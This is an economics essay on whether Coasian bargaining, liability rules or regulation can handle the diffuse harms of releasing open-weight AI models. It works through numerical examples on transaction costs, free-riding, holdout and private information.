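# Coasian Bargaining over the Diffuse Harms of Open-Weight AI Models

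## The Coase theorem, open-weight models and who pays

In Coasian bargaining, named after the British economist Ronald Coase, two sides settle a conflict over harm by private deal, and the side that cares more about the outcome pays the other to go along with it. According to the Coase theorem, which other economists drew from his work, when legal rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the people who cause a harm and the people who suffer it will agree on the efficient outcome, whoever holds the right at the start. The efficient outcome is the one with the largest total of gains minus harms, whoever receives them.

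Economists have mostly applied the Coase theorem to smoke, noise and straying cattle. Open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, run and modify, raise the same conflict on a larger scale. The developer, the organisation that trains a model and decides whether to release it, gains from a release. The affected public is everyone exposed to the harms that other people then do with the model, which can fall on almost anyone. The law could let the developer release freely and leave the public to pay for restraint, or it could make the developer pay for the harm. If the theorem applied, that choice would affect only who ends up richer. But the theorem holds only under conditions that are stricter than most short statements of it suggest.

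### Pigou's remedy and Coase's reply

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. Factory smoke is the textbook case. The owner pays for coal and wages but not for the damage to his neighbours' washing and lungs, so he makes more smoke than he would if he bore that cost too. A. C. Pigou, author of *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), gave economists their usual remedy, which is to make the owner bear the cost, most simply through a tax equal to the damage.

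Coase (1960) objected in *The Problem of Social Cost* that this framing leaves out half of the choice, because stopping A from harming B harms A. He illustrated this with an 1879 London lawsuit between a confectioner and the doctor next door. The confectioner had used his mortars and pestles for decades without complaint, until the doctor built a consulting room against the kitchen wall and the noise kept him from listening to his patients' chests. The court sided with the doctor. Coase pointed out that the machinery would have disturbed nobody if the doctor had built elsewhere, so both men caused the damage. The economic question was whether the extra doctoring was worth more than the lost confectionery.

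The judges' ruling also did not settle how the two men would use their premises, whatever the judges believed. If the machinery earned the confectioner more than it cost the doctor, the confectioner could buy the doctor's permission to run it. If the confectioner had won, the doctor could have paid him to stop, but would have done so only if quiet was worth more than the machinery. Coase worked through the arithmetic using a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. A third steer destroys $3 worth. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he forgoes that money by keeping it. Either way the third steer costs him $3, so he keeps it only if the extra meat is worth more.

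Coase also doubted that a tax equal to the damage would be right, even if somebody could calculate it. Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year, a device that prevents it costs $90, and the neighbours could avoid the harm for $40 by moving or taking precautions. The tax induces the factory to spend $90 on a problem that $40 would have solved. Much the same applies to AI. If hospitals and banks can harden their systems against a model for less than it would cost to withhold the model, hardening is the better answer, and a charge on the developer alone will not bring it about.

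### Two claims and what each one needs

*The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020), a review of six decades of dispute, distinguishes two claims in the argument. The efficiency claim is that the parties reach an efficient outcome. The invariance claim is that they reach the same outcome whichever party holds the right. Many economists don't accept the invariance claim, and defending the efficiency claim doesn't require it.

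The Coase theorem's efficiency claim assumes rational parties and zero transaction costs. Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating, and enforcing a deal, but the theorem needs a broader definition. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) took "no transaction costs" to include perfect knowledge and the absence of any obstacle to negotiation. Medema agrees that everyone must know what the outcome is worth to everyone else, and that rights must be complete. The theorem is false under a narrower definition, because someone who can hide what a deal is worth to him can bluff for a better price and lose the deal. Critics call the theorem a tautology under the broader definition, which makes it true, and Medema replies that all provable theorems are tautologies.

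Invariance needs two further conditions. What people would pay or accept must not change with the wealth that the right itself confers, and nobody's bid may be limited by what they can afford. Economists express the first as a restriction on utility functions. Lü (2025), in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*, gives the version that the economist Leonid Hurwicz worked with, known as quasi-linear preferences:

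U(x, m) = v(x) + m

Here x is the amount of the contested thing, m is money, and v(x) is the value of x to the person, which doesn't depend on how much money he has. Real preferences often lack this form. Calabresi and Melamed imagine two neighbours, one who likes noise and one who likes silence. A legal right to make noise leaves the first neighbour richer and the second poorer than a legal right to silence would. The two may therefore agree on a different amount of noise under each rule, even if negotiating costs them nothing.

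### An assumption Coase did not believe in

Coase never presented any of this as a theorem. By Medema's account, the negotiation result was a "useful fiction", meant to show that Pigou's taxes were unnecessary in the frictionless world assumed by the economics of Coase's day. It took up 14 of the article's 44 pages. George Stigler, a colleague at Chicago, coined the name in a 1966 textbook, with a one-line version whose only stated condition was perfect competition. Dozens of other versions followed, many of them inconsistent with each other. Coase himself left the subject alone for about twenty years.

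Most of his article is about bargaining that has costs. He called costless bargaining a "very unrealistic assumption" and listed what a real bargain involves: finding out whom one has to deal with, telling them that one wants to deal and on what terms, negotiating, drawing up the contract, and checking that everyone keeps to it. If these steps cost more than the deal would gain, the parties won't make the deal. The law's initial assignment of the right then decides who keeps it, even if it is worth far more to the other side.

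The closest parallel to a released model in the article is factory smoke that affects a town. Coase first considered putting all the affected activities under a single firm, whose managers would weigh the smoke against the damage, but conceded that this might be impossible when smoke affects "a vast number of people engaged in a wide variety of activities". The remaining option was direct government regulation, which he thought particularly likely to improve matters when many people are involved and the costs of handling the problem through the market or the firm are high. He did not suggest that the townspeople should bargain with the factory. According to Medema, Coase had already written in 1959, about radio interference, that large numbers of parties could make negotiation too costly and strengthen the case for regulation.

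Even so, Coase was not enthusiastic about regulators. He described them as fallible, open to political pressure and free of competitors, and he expected that doing nothing would often be the cheapest course. But his 1960 article does not support leaving a widely spread harm to private deals. Medema regards the theorem as a benchmark that fits no actual policy problem but is useful for showing which departure from the ideal causes the trouble in a given case.

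### What happens when a developer releases weights

A trained AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. A developer can keep the file on its own computers and sell access. The developer then sees customers' requests and can refuse some of them, cut off a customer, fix a fault quickly or withdraw the model.

Publishing the file ends that control. Copying it costs almost nothing, so the developer soon has no control over how many copies exist. Anyone with suitable hardware can train the model further on their own data. A hospital can do this to adapt the model to medical notes, and a user can do it to remove the refusals that the developer trained into it. The developer can take down its own download page, but it cannot recall the copies on other people's disks, which will keep working. A licence may prohibit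 certain uses, but a developer who does not know who the users are will have trouble enforcing it.

This case differs from Coase's examples because the developer cannot recall the weights after release. Coase's rancher can still sell his third steer, and his confectioner can stop using his mortars once the doctor pays him. If either bargain proves a mistake, the parties can make another. Bargaining over the weights has to happen before release, because afterwards the developer can no longer be paid to withhold them. The parties must therefore put a price on the harm before anyone has seen it.

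An open-weight release also means that someone other than the developer does the direct harm, such as writing the fraudulent email or the malware. Environmental law has the same difficulty. *The Polluter-Pays Principle in Climate Change Law* (Heine, Faure and Dominioni, 2020) quotes a textbook's question about whether the polluter in the case of car traffic is the driver, the carmaker, the fuel company or all of them. Coase would have said all of them. He discussed a Victorian case in which a man's chimneys began to smoke because his neighbour had built a high wall beside them, and he held the wall-builder and the man who lit the fires equally responsible. Calling the developer the polluter therefore does not settle who is to blame. The reason to bargain with the developer is practical. Before the release, it is a single, identifiable party that can prevent every later use of the model file,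 which nobody can do afterwards.

### Two assignments, four rules

Under pollutee pays, the developer may release a model freely, and those who want restraint must pay for it. Polluter pays instead requires the developer to obtain consent for the harm or compensate those harmed. The OECD Council recommended polluter pays to governments in 1972, and it later entered the Rio Declaration and the European Union's treaties. Heine and colleagues note that lawyers usually take the principle to mean paying for damage after it occurs, while economists take it to mean facing the cost early enough to prevent the damage. The economists' meaning is more useful for open-weight models because nobody can recall the weights after release.

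The "pollutee pays" principle offends most people's sense of justice. The economist William Baumol complained that, by Coase's reasoning, a murder victim is always an accessory to the crime. Medema answers that the theorem is only a claim that, under ideal conditions, the same activities would go ahead whoever paid, not a recommendation that victims should pay.

The law must also decide how strongly to protect whichever side it favours, and here Calabresi and Melamed made the contribution for which lawyers remember them. A property rule protects a right that others can take only with its holder's consent, at a price the holder accepts. A liability rule protects a right that others can take without consent if they pay damages set by a court or the state. Crossing this distinction with the two assignments gives four rules, which Kennedy and Fisher (2006), in *Introduction to Guido Calabresi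 and Douglas Melamed*, explain through disputes between neighbours. Applied to the release of a model, they look like this:

| | Property rule | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Polluter pays** | **Rule 1.** The developer may not release until the affected public consents, at a price the public accepts. | **Rule 2.** The developer may release without asking, and pays damages that a court or agency sets. |
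| **Pollutee pays** | **Rule 3.** The developer may release. Objectors must persuade it to hold back, at a price it accepts. | **Rule 4.** The developer may release unless the public pays it a sum that a court or agency sets. If the public pays, the developer must hold back. |

Judges had long known the first three rules. Rule 1 is an injunction, and Rule 3 applies when a court refuses the complainant any remedy. Under Rule 2, a careless driver who injures a pedestrian owes damages but never had to ask the pedestrian's permission. Kennedy and Fisher also cite *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement*, in which a cement company could keep harming its neighbours if it paid a fixed sum for past and future injury.

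Rule 4 was the article's new idea, and the Arizona Supreme Court reached it independently at almost the same time, in *Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb Development*. A builder had extended a retirement community towards an existing cattle feedlot, then sued over the flies and the smell. The court ordered the feedlot to close and the builder to pay the reasonable cost of moving it or shutting it down. For AI, the equivalent would be for a government to order a developer to keep a model closed and pay it for the lost business, much as the state buys land for a road. The developer could not hold out for more than the official price, but it would have good reason to exaggerate what the release was worth.

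The order of events under Rule 4 matters more for weights than for feedlots. *Victim Pays Damages to Tortfeasor*, in the *McGill Law Journal*, describes the conventional version, in which the injurer must stop only after the victim has collected the money and paid it. The article argues for changing that order where the harmful activity has social and economic value. A feedlot that runs for another year while its neighbours raise funds does another year's harm, but a developer that remains free to release its weights during that year can make the whole proceeding pointless. A workable Rule 4 for AI would therefore need the developer to withhold the weights first and receive its money later.

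For Calabresi and Melamed, the choice among the four rules depends on the circumstances. Their advice on efficiency was to put the cost on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply or, if nobody knows who that is, on whoever can most cheaply correct a mistake by striking a deal. Kennedy and Fisher infer that property rules suit cases where bargaining is cheap. Liability rules may do better where the number of parties leads to holdout (refusing consent to get a larger share of the gains) or free-riding (leaving others to pay for something one will enjoy anyway), if the court can set a sensible price. Calabresi and Melamed also allowed for rights that nobody may sell. A statute that forbade the release of certain models, whatever the developer offered, would create such a right.

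### A bargain between two parties

Suppose one developer faces one affected party, and both know all the figures. In case A, the release is worth $60m to the developer and costs the affected party $100m. In case B, it is worth $100m to the developer and costs the affected party $60m. Compared with no release and no payments, releasing the model loses $40m in total in case A and gains $40m in case B, so the efficient decision is to withhold in A and release in B. The table shows what the two would agree if a property rule protected whoever held the right.

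| | Pollutee pays (Rule 3) | Polluter pays (Rule 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Case A:** worth $60m, costs $100m | **Withheld.** The affected party pays the developer between $60m and $100m. | **Withheld.** No payment. The developer would offer at most $60m for a consent that costs $100m to give. |
| **Case B:** worth $100m, costs $60m | **Released.** No payment. The affected party would offer at most $60m for restraint that costs the developer $100m. | **Released.** The developer pays the affected party between $60m and $100m. |

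In each row, the decision about the model is the same under both rules and only the payments differ. If the parties split the gain evenly, any payment is $80m. In case A, pollutee pays leaves the developer $80m better off and the affected party $80m worse off, while polluter pays leaves both at zero. In case B, pollutee pays leaves the developer $100m better off and the affected party $60m worse off, while polluter pays leaves each of them $20m better off. In both cases, switching from pollutee pays to polluter pays moves $80m from the developer to the affected party.

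The liability rules lead to the same decisions if the official price is right. Under Rule 2, the developer in case A does not release the model because it would owe $100m in damages. In case B it releases the model, pays $60m in damages and keeps $40m. Under Rule 4, the affected party in case A pays the official price of $60m to stop the release and avoid a $100m loss. In case B, stopping the release would cost $100m to avoid a $60m loss, so the affected party does not pay and the developer releases the model.

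Small changes to the figures show how much the result depends on the conditions. If the affected party in case A has only $30m, then under pollutee pays it cannot meet the developer's minimum of $60m, so the developer releases the model and the two together lose $40m. Under polluter pays, the affected party's lack of money makes no difference. Medema observes that in the theorem's frictionless world a party could borrow the price if the harm were a loss of wealth, since the deal would leave it with the means to repay. A bank that expected $100m of fraud could therefore borrow, but people who stood to lose their health or safety could not, because avoiding that loss would give them no income to repay a lender.

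Suppose instead that the affected party has enough money but values the harm differently depending on whether it starts with the right to block release. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. This party, for example, might accept no less than $100m to consent to release but pay no more than $50m to prevent it. In Case A, the model then stays closed under polluter pays, because the $60m gain from release is too small to buy consent. Under pollutee pays it is released, because $50m is too little to make up for losing that gain. Invariance therefore fails even though bargaining is free and the figures are common knowledge. There is also no simple notion of the efficient outcome, because the sum of gains and harms depends on whether the harm counts as $100m or $50m.

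The example also assumes there is only one developer to pay. Medema reports a long argument over this point, which ended in a distinction between closed groups, which a newcomer can join only by buying a right from an existing member, and open groups, which anyone may enter. Bargaining with an open group is not guaranteed to be efficient. Landowners around an airport form a closed group. Model development is open to anyone with enough computing power and skill, so an affected party that pays one developer $80m for restraint may face a second developer with a similar model the following month, perhaps one attracted by the first payment. Stanislaw Wellisz, an early critic, joked that under Coase's scheme any activity could be profitable if it was annoying enough.

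The polluter-pays principle has a matching weakness, which Coase found by reworking Pigou's example of sparks from railway engines damaging the woods beside the line. In Coase's version the sparks burn crops. A farmer who receives full compensation no longer cares whether his crop burns, so he plants right up to the track. In Coase's figures, the yearly damage from one train rises from $60 to $120, the railway can no longer cover its costs and closes, and total production is $20 lower than if the railway had never been liable. A company sure of full compensation for any AI-assisted break-in would likewise have little reason to spend money on its own security. If bargaining cost nothing, the developer would pay the company to take precautions, but otherwise the company would take too few.

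The last omission, which may be the largest for open weights, is uncaptured benefits, the value that a free download gives users and others without earning the developer anything. The $60m in case A is only what the release is worth to the developer. If users would gain another $70m, the release is worth $130m against a harm of $100m, and releasing the model becomes efficient. If only the developer and the affected party bargain, the developer would still withhold it under either assignment. To change that, users would have to join the bargain and contribute more than $40m in total, but each user does best if the others pay.

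## Bargaining theory when millions are affected

Cases A and B had one affected party each, while a released model can harm millions of people. Suppose the harm falls evenly on 10 million people, so that a release costs each of them $10 in case A and $6 in case B. The developer's gains are unchanged, so the efficient decision is still to withhold in A and release in B, and it is still worth $40m more than the wrong one.

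### The cost of reaching everyone

Somebody now has to find 10 million people, explain the offer, get their agreement and move their money. If that costs $5 per person, bargaining costs $50m, which is more than the parties could gain from any deal. Nobody bargains, so whoever held the legal right at the start keeps it.

| | Pollutee pays (Rule 3) | Polluter pays (Rule 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Case A:** worth $60m, costs $100m | **Released, a loss of $40m.** The public would have to spend $50m on bargaining and at least $60m on the developer to avoid $100m of harm. | **Withheld, the efficient outcome.** |
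| **Case B:** worth $100m, costs $60m | **Released, the efficient outcome.** | **Withheld, a loss of $40m.** The developer would have to spend $50m on bargaining and at least $60m on compensation for a release worth $100m. |

A pollutee-pays rule leads to the right outcome in case B and the wrong one in case A, and a public right of refusal does the opposite. To choose well between the two rules, a lawmaker would have to know whether the harm exceeds the developer's gain, but bargaining was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

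The $5 figure is invented, but any figure above $4 gives the same result. The small stake per person causes the problem, since the total is no larger than before. Someone with $10 at stake has little reason even to read the offer. If the same $100m fell on ten banks, each would have $10m at stake, and the cost of contacting them would hardly matter.

### Free-riding and holdout

Suppose better software, or AI agents acting for people, cut the $5 to zero. In case A under pollutee pays, $6 from each person would meet the developer's minimum and leave everyone $4 better off. But one person's $6 is only a ten-millionth of the price. If the others pay, the model stays closed whether or not she does, and if they don't, her $6 buys nothing. Nor can the others withhold the benefit from her if she refuses to pay, because a model that stays closed for them stays closed for her too. Medema reports that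 the economists Sandeep Baliga and Eric Maskin think "even a diehard Coasian" should accept that the theorem fails here.

An organiser could try an all-or-nothing contract, under which everyone pays $6 or everyone gets a refund. Each signature would then be decisive, and the contract would work in theory if everybody were known to lose exactly $10. In practice, an organiser with 9,999,999 signatures would be unlikely to cancel the contract over one missing $6 payment, so people who foresee this can decline to sign.

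Under a polluter-pays rule, the problem is holdout, where people withhold consent to get a higher payment. In case B the developer needs 10 million consents and can pay up to $40m more than the harm before the release stops being worthwhile. Once everyone else has agreed at $6 each, the last signature is worth about $40m to the developer, so everyone would like to sign last. If 41 people demand $1m each, the deal fails. The law could end the holdout by letting a majority or a public body consent on everyone's behalf. But anyone who objected would then bear the harm without having agreed to it, so the bargain would no longer be voluntary in the theorem's sense.

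Coase didn't think this sort of manoeuvring mattered much. By Medema's account, he expected people to accept a reasonable division of the gains, just as a group that found a $100 bill on the pavement would share it rather than tear it up. Robert Cooter, a law-and-economics scholar, thought the case for a "Hobbes theorem", in which people never agree how to divide the gains, was about as strong as the case for Coase's. Some defenders of Coase classify free-riding as a transaction cost that the parties create voluntarily, so a world without transaction costs would have no free-riding. That keeps the theorem true but makes it irrelevant to a public of 10 million.

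### Two parties with secrets

Free-riders and holdouts both exploit private information, meaning facts that one party knows and the others cannot check. Private information can prevent a worthwhile deal even between two parties, as the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 for one buyer, one seller and one indivisible item. Each side knows what the item is worth to itself but has only a probability distribution for its value to the other. The two values are independent, and neither side can be sure in advance that a deal is worth making. Either side may walk away, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure completes every deal worth making.

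The reason is easiest to see under pollutee pays, where the affected party buys restraint and the developer sells it. Let h be the harm and v the release's value to the developer. If the price depends on what the affected party reports, she will be tempted to understate h, so a procedure that keeps her honest might charge her v. If the developer's payment depends on what it reports, it will be tempted to overstate v, so the procedure might pay it h. Whenever a deal is worth making, h is larger than v, so the developer receives more than the affected party pays, and someone outside the deal has to supply the difference. The theorem's proof shows that no other set of payments removes the need for outside money.

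McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, restate the theorem in a form that allows a rough measure of the damage. Suppose h and v could each be anything from zero to $200m, with every figure equally likely. A procedure can then be honest, voluntary and free of subsidy only if the following average, in millions of dollars, is not negative:

M = average of [(2h − 200) − 2v], counting zero when no deal is made

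The term 2h − 200 is the harm minus the discount needed to get the affected party to report it truthfully, and 2v is the developer's value plus the premium needed to get the developer to do the same. If the parties made every deal in which h exceeded v, M would be about −33, so the procedure would need an average subsidy of $33m. The best procedure that needs no subsidy produces a deal only when h exceeds v by at least $50m, and it captures about 84% of the available gains. In Case A the gain is $40m, so there is no deal and the developer releases the model.

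If the affected party holds the right, the developer is the buyer. A deal goes through only when v exceeds h by at least $50m, so in case B the model stays closed. In both cases, bargaining fails by leaving the legal default in place. McKelvey and Page showed that the same bias toward the default holds for harms that come in degrees, provided that the distributions are uniform and the payoffs have the usual curved shape. In their main example, x is the amount of harmful activity, from 0 to 1. The polluter gains b(2x − x²), the victim loses cx², and the efficient amount is b/(b + c). When b and c are each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the efficient amount averages one half. Every possible bargaining procedure gives an average below one half if the victim holds the right and above one half if the polluter does. For a model, x could stand for how early the developer releases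 it, or how much of its dangerous capability the developer leaves in.

Huber and Wirl (1998), in *The Polluter Pays versus the Pollutee Pays Principle under Asymmetric Information*, found the same bias towards whoever holds the right. The invariance claim therefore fails along with the efficiency claim, even when people have quasi-linear preferences. But a loss of 16% of the gains is modest, and if two parties had no worse problem, a private bargain might be good enough.

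Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, offer a more hopeful result for two parties who start out not knowing their own payoffs. An upstream firm and a downstream firm repeatedly choose from a fixed set of actions, and the upstream firm's choice affects the downstream firm's profit. Without payments between them, the total loss compared with the best joint choice grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the downstream firm can offer money for a particular action, it can set its offers so that the average loss per round approaches zero, provided the upstream firm follows a learning rule whose average regret also approaches zero.

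This kind of trial-and-error learning would suit a farmer and a waterworks that settle again every season. It fits a model release less well, because a released model cannot be withdrawn once the public has learned what harm it does. Developers and the public could learn across successive generations of models, but every model released by mistake would stay in circulation. The upstream firm also learns only which offers are profitable, whereas a real developer might turn down a good offer to get a better one.

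### Why more people make it worse

The loss grows with the number of people who hold private information. *Pollution claim settlements under private information* (Rob, 1989) studies a firm that must compensate every resident of a town before it may pollute. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies the general case of a yes-or-no decision that everyone must agree to. Each person privately knows what a yes is worth to them, and these values are independent. Under very mild further conditions, the probability that the group says yes when it should goes to zero as the group grows.

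Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, explains that whether residents understate or overstate their suffering from pollution depends on who holds the property right. If the firm has the right to pollute, residents have to pay it to stop, and any reasonable scheme asks more from those who suffer more, so they understate their suffering. If residents have the right to prevent pollution, the firm has to pay them to allow it, so they overstate their suffering. In both cases, a resident who lies risks wrecking a deal she wants. That risk shrinks as the town grows, while the money she saves or gains by lying stays the same.

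Case A shows how fast it shrinks. Suppose each of the 10 million people has an independent 50% chance of being exposed to the model's harms. Each exposed person would lose $20 and the rest nothing, so the average loss is still $10. Only the people themselves know whether they are exposed. An organiser asks everyone, and buys restraint from the developer if enough people say yes. Charging about 5 million exposed people $12 each would raise the $60m.

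An exposed person who tells the truth pays $12. If she denies it she pays nothing, and the lie hurts her only if her answer would have tipped the decision. Suppose the organiser makes each answer as important as possible, by setting the required number exactly where the count is most likely to fall. The chance that one answer in 10 million tips the decision is then

√(2 / (π × 10,000,000)) ≈ 0.00025, or about 1 in 4,000.

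Answering truthfully is therefore worth at most $20 × 0.00025, or half a cent, to her. She won't pay more than that, so 5 million people like her will contribute about $25,000 towards a price of $60m. If the required number were set at the efficient level, 3 million, the organiser would raise even less. The count is practically certain to pass 3 million, so no single answer would make a difference and nobody would have a reason to pay.

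Among 100 people with the same average harm, restraint would cost at least $600 and the exposed ones would contribute at most $80. Going from 100 people to 10 million multiplies the price by 100,000 but contributions by only about 316, because contributions grow with the square root of the number of people. Everyone in this example can be almost certain that restraint is worth buying, but that doesn't secure a deal. Two parties could trade at $80m if both knew that the harm exceeded that amount and the developer's value did not. Mailath and Postlewaite give an example in which everybody knows that the group should say yes, yet the probability that it does goes to zero as the group grows.

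The matching calculation for holdout uses case B, in which half the people lose $12 from a release and half lose nothing, for an average of $6. Anyone who really is exposed will refuse less than $12. The developer can't tell who is exposed, so it has to pay the others practically the same to stop them from claiming exposure. The total is about $120m for a release worth $100m, so the developer gives up, although the true harm is only $60m.

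If the release were worth $130m, the developer could pay everyone $12 without checking their claims and still make a profit. Holdout of this kind prevents a worthwhile deal only when the value of the release lies between the total harm and what the developer would owe if everyone made the largest believable claim. For a released model, the largest believable claims would add up to a very large sum, because almost anybody could say they expected to be the next victim of an expensive fraud and nobody could show that they were wrong.

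### When one person's harm is a clue to another's

These results assume that one person's harm gives no information about anyone else's. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, objected that people often form their views from the same evidence. His example was chlorofluorocarbons, gases that damage the ozone layer. Once scientists reported the damage, many people were likely to change their minds at the same time about the plants that emitted the gases. A well-publicised fraud committed with an open-weight model would probably shift many people's opinions about releases in the same way.

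When harms are correlated, individuals are less able to bluff about their own, because a mediator who has heard from everyone else can partly predict what the last person should say. Pesendorfer proved that with any degree of correlation, the probability that a worthwhile project goes ahead rises to one as the group grows, the reverse of what happens with independent harms. The result depends heavily on three conditions: the mediator never asks the residents for money, it has to break even only on average, and for every possible level of harm there is some chance that everyone suffers exactly that level.

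His cheapest scheme pays people who report harm only if everyone reports harm. Someone who is unharmed thinks this less likely than someone who is harmed, so she has less reason to report harm, and the difference grows with the size of the group. This works as an existence proof, but the payments are bizarre. In case B, the harm is $12 for each exposed person. Suppose that the share of people exposed is equally likely to be anything from none to all. The scheme would then have about a 1 in 10 million chance of paying out, and if it did, it would owe each of the 10 million people some $42m, or more than $400 trillion altogether. The developer would not release the model in that event, because the total harm would be $120m.

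Pesendorfer recognises that such a scheme exposes the government to very large random gains and losses. He finds that when the mediator has to balance its books every time, large groups still reach agreement with positive probability. So the collapse of that probability to zero depends on independence, and harms from AI models are probably not independent. Nobody has turned his finding into a procedure that the public could use.

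### The choice to stay away

Even with perfect information, the bargain can still fail if people can decline to take part. *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (Dixit and Olson, 1997) argues that economists had not taken the word "voluntary" seriously. In its two-stage model, people first decide independently whether to take part, and the participants then bargain without friction, as Coase imagined. The outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but very small transaction costs are enough to prevent the efficient one.

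In case A, suppose everyone knows that each person would lose $10 and that the developer will accept $60m. If 7 million people turn up to bargain, they will each pay about $8.57 and buy restraint. Any one of them could have stayed at home, kept the money and had the same protection, because the others would still have made the deal. The same is true of any group larger than 6,000,001. A group of exactly that size values restraint at $60,000,010. Every member is needed, because if one left, the rest would have nothing to gain from a deal. But the group has only $10 of gain to share, which is less than 0.0002 cents each, while the 3,999,999 people who stayed away gain $10 each. If turning up costs a participant one cent or takes a minute of her time, she will stay away too.

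Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, looked for a case with no efficient equilibrium. (An equilibrium is a set of choices that nobody would want to change alone.) Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together and split the gain, each is better off by 8. But suppose family A refuses to discuss it. Family B then buys a cable alone, knowing that A will later pay 12 for access to a good cable or 10 for access to a poor one. B would gain 4 from the good cable and 5 from the poor one, so it buys the poor one. A then gains 10, which is more than the 8 it would have gained from buying the good cable together.

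The loss on the island is small, 1 out of a possible 16, and it depends on A's being able to avoid hearing any offers. Paltseva and Ellingsen's *Confining the Coase Theorem* uses a more general model of contract negotiations and finds that two players always reach an efficient outcome. When there are more than two players and participation is voluntary, every consistent equilibrium is inefficient in some situations, typically because people stay out of the contract and too little of a public good is produced. The island families had something to sell, since B could disconnect A's house, but people who pay a developer for restraint can't charge their neighbours for benefiting from it.

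In the laboratory, Hong and Lim (2016) found a smaller shortfall than Dixit and Olson's theory predicts. In theory, too, organised groups can sometimes succeed. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, study groups that succeed if a certain fraction of members take on a private cost. As a group grows, its probability of success approaches either one or zero, depending on how fast the required fraction falls. Even where the probability approaches zero, good organisation helps considerably in groups of limited size. Case A presumably falls into this second category, because the required fraction stays at 60% however many people share the harm. Success would be more likely if a few banks or insurers bore so much of the harm that they could cover the $60m between them.

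### A little coercion and the right assignment

Dixit and Olson's remedy was a kind of coercion, and Neeman worked out how much of it a large group would need. He first considered avoiding coercion by dividing the right between the firm and the residents. Residents understate their harm when the firm holds the whole right and overstate it when they hold it themselves, so dividing it might leave them no reason to do either. In his model, the firm may produce up to some level without asking, and any resident may veto production above that level. A law on AI could similarly let developers release models freely up to some level of capability and require consent beyond it.

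An efficient level is hard to find. In Neeman's example with fifteen residents, voluntary bargaining is efficient if the limit on what the firm may produce without consent is between 53.1% and 53.8% of full capacity. If the payoffs are slightly more curved, no limit works. Neeman notes that a range allows for small errors and changes in circumstances, so a legislature could set levels for broad classes of conflict. But a range less than one percentage point wide leaves little room for error, and the legislature would need good estimates of everybody's payoffs to find it.

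His other proposal is compulsory arbitration. Any party may force the others before an arbitrator, who picks the efficient outcome and sets payments that make it in everyone's interest to be honest. Some parties may end up worse off than if they had exercised their rights, and Neeman measures coercion by the size of that loss. He then assumes that the firm's profit is public knowledge, that payoffs are linear and that residents' harms are independent draws from one distribution. With the right initial assignment of rights, total coercion shrinks exponentially towards zero as the town grows. Only the firm has to be compelled, and it still makes a profit.

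This only partly answers Rob and Mailath and Postlewaite, because it depends on the right starting assignment. Under that assignment, the share of production that the firm may carry out without consent equals the probability that production is efficient, as estimated by a resident who suffers no harm himself. With millions of people, that probability is almost exactly zero or one. In case A, where the average harm of $10 exceeds the developer's $6 a head, nearly the whole right must go to the public, while in case B nearly all of it must go to the developer. The arbitrator hardly has to coerce anyone, because the lawmaker has already chosen the efficient outcome by assigning the right.

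Under Neeman's scheme, the lawmaker needs to know only the average harm, not how much each person suffers. For factory smoke, a survey of a few thousand households might be enough to estimate this average. But before a model is released, people do not know how much it will harm them, so a survey would mostly collect guesses. Neeman concluded more broadly that compulsory settlement can work better than voluntary bargaining over firmly held rights. He thought this explained why liability rules do better than property rules when an activity harms outsiders.

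### Paying for restraint

Taxation is the most familiar form of coercion. A government could tax the 10 million people in case A to raise $60m or more and, as their only representative, pay the developer for restraint. That would end the free-riding, but the payment itself would still cause three problems.

Only the developer knows whether it would have released its model without the payment. Developers keep many models closed for ordinary commercial reasons, and one that has already decided to do so has an incentive to claim that it plans a release. Suppose ten developers each have a model like the one in case A, and six of them never meant to release it. A government that cannot tell them apart pays all ten $60m, so it spends $600m to prevent four releases. That is $150m for each $100m of harm avoided, although each contract seemed to avoid that harm for $60m when it was signed. The government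 never discovers the mistake, because a model that the payment kept closed looks the same as one that would have stayed closed anyway. Under a polluter-pays rule, the government doesn't have to guess what a developer would have done, because the developer owes nothing until it releases a model.

Paying for restraint also rewards threats. A developer that would gain nothing from a release could still demand up to $100m in case A, because that is what restraint is worth to the public. Jerome Rothenberg, whom Medema cites, predicted in 1970 that a "highly profitable" industry would grow up to sell protection of this kind. Defenders of Coase answered that a payment under threat only transfers money, and that waste arises only if people spend resources on making the threat. Coase had excluded spending "solely to establish a claim" in his 1959 article, but he left the exclusion out in 1960. Such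 spending is hard to exclude with AI models, because a developer must train a dangerous model before it can credibly threaten to release one, and training uses chips, electricity and engineers. The developer can also demand payment again unless someone can verify that it has deleted every copy of the weights.

Harold Demsetz, another defender, argued that competition among extortionists would drive the price of extortion to zero. That works if the victim needs to pay only the cheapest one. But if five developers hold similar models, withholding four of them does little good once the fifth is released, so the public must pay all five developers or none.

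Bargaining with just two developers can be difficult, even if no others appear. Medema describes an example from the economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen, in which factories A and B pollute a third firm, C. Operating separately, A earns $3,000, B earns $8,000 and C earns $24,000. Their combined earnings are highest, at $40,000, if both factories close. If C has the right to clean air, the three reach this outcome. If the factories have the right to pollute, C offers A $3,000 and B $8,000 to close. But A and B could make $15,000 by joining forces, so A offers B $8,300 to reject C's offer, and C responds by offering B $8,400 to abandon A. The offers can continue indefinitely because A and B can secure $15,000 as a pair, A and C $31,000, and B and C $36,000. Giving every pair at least that much would take $41,000, but only $40,000 is available.

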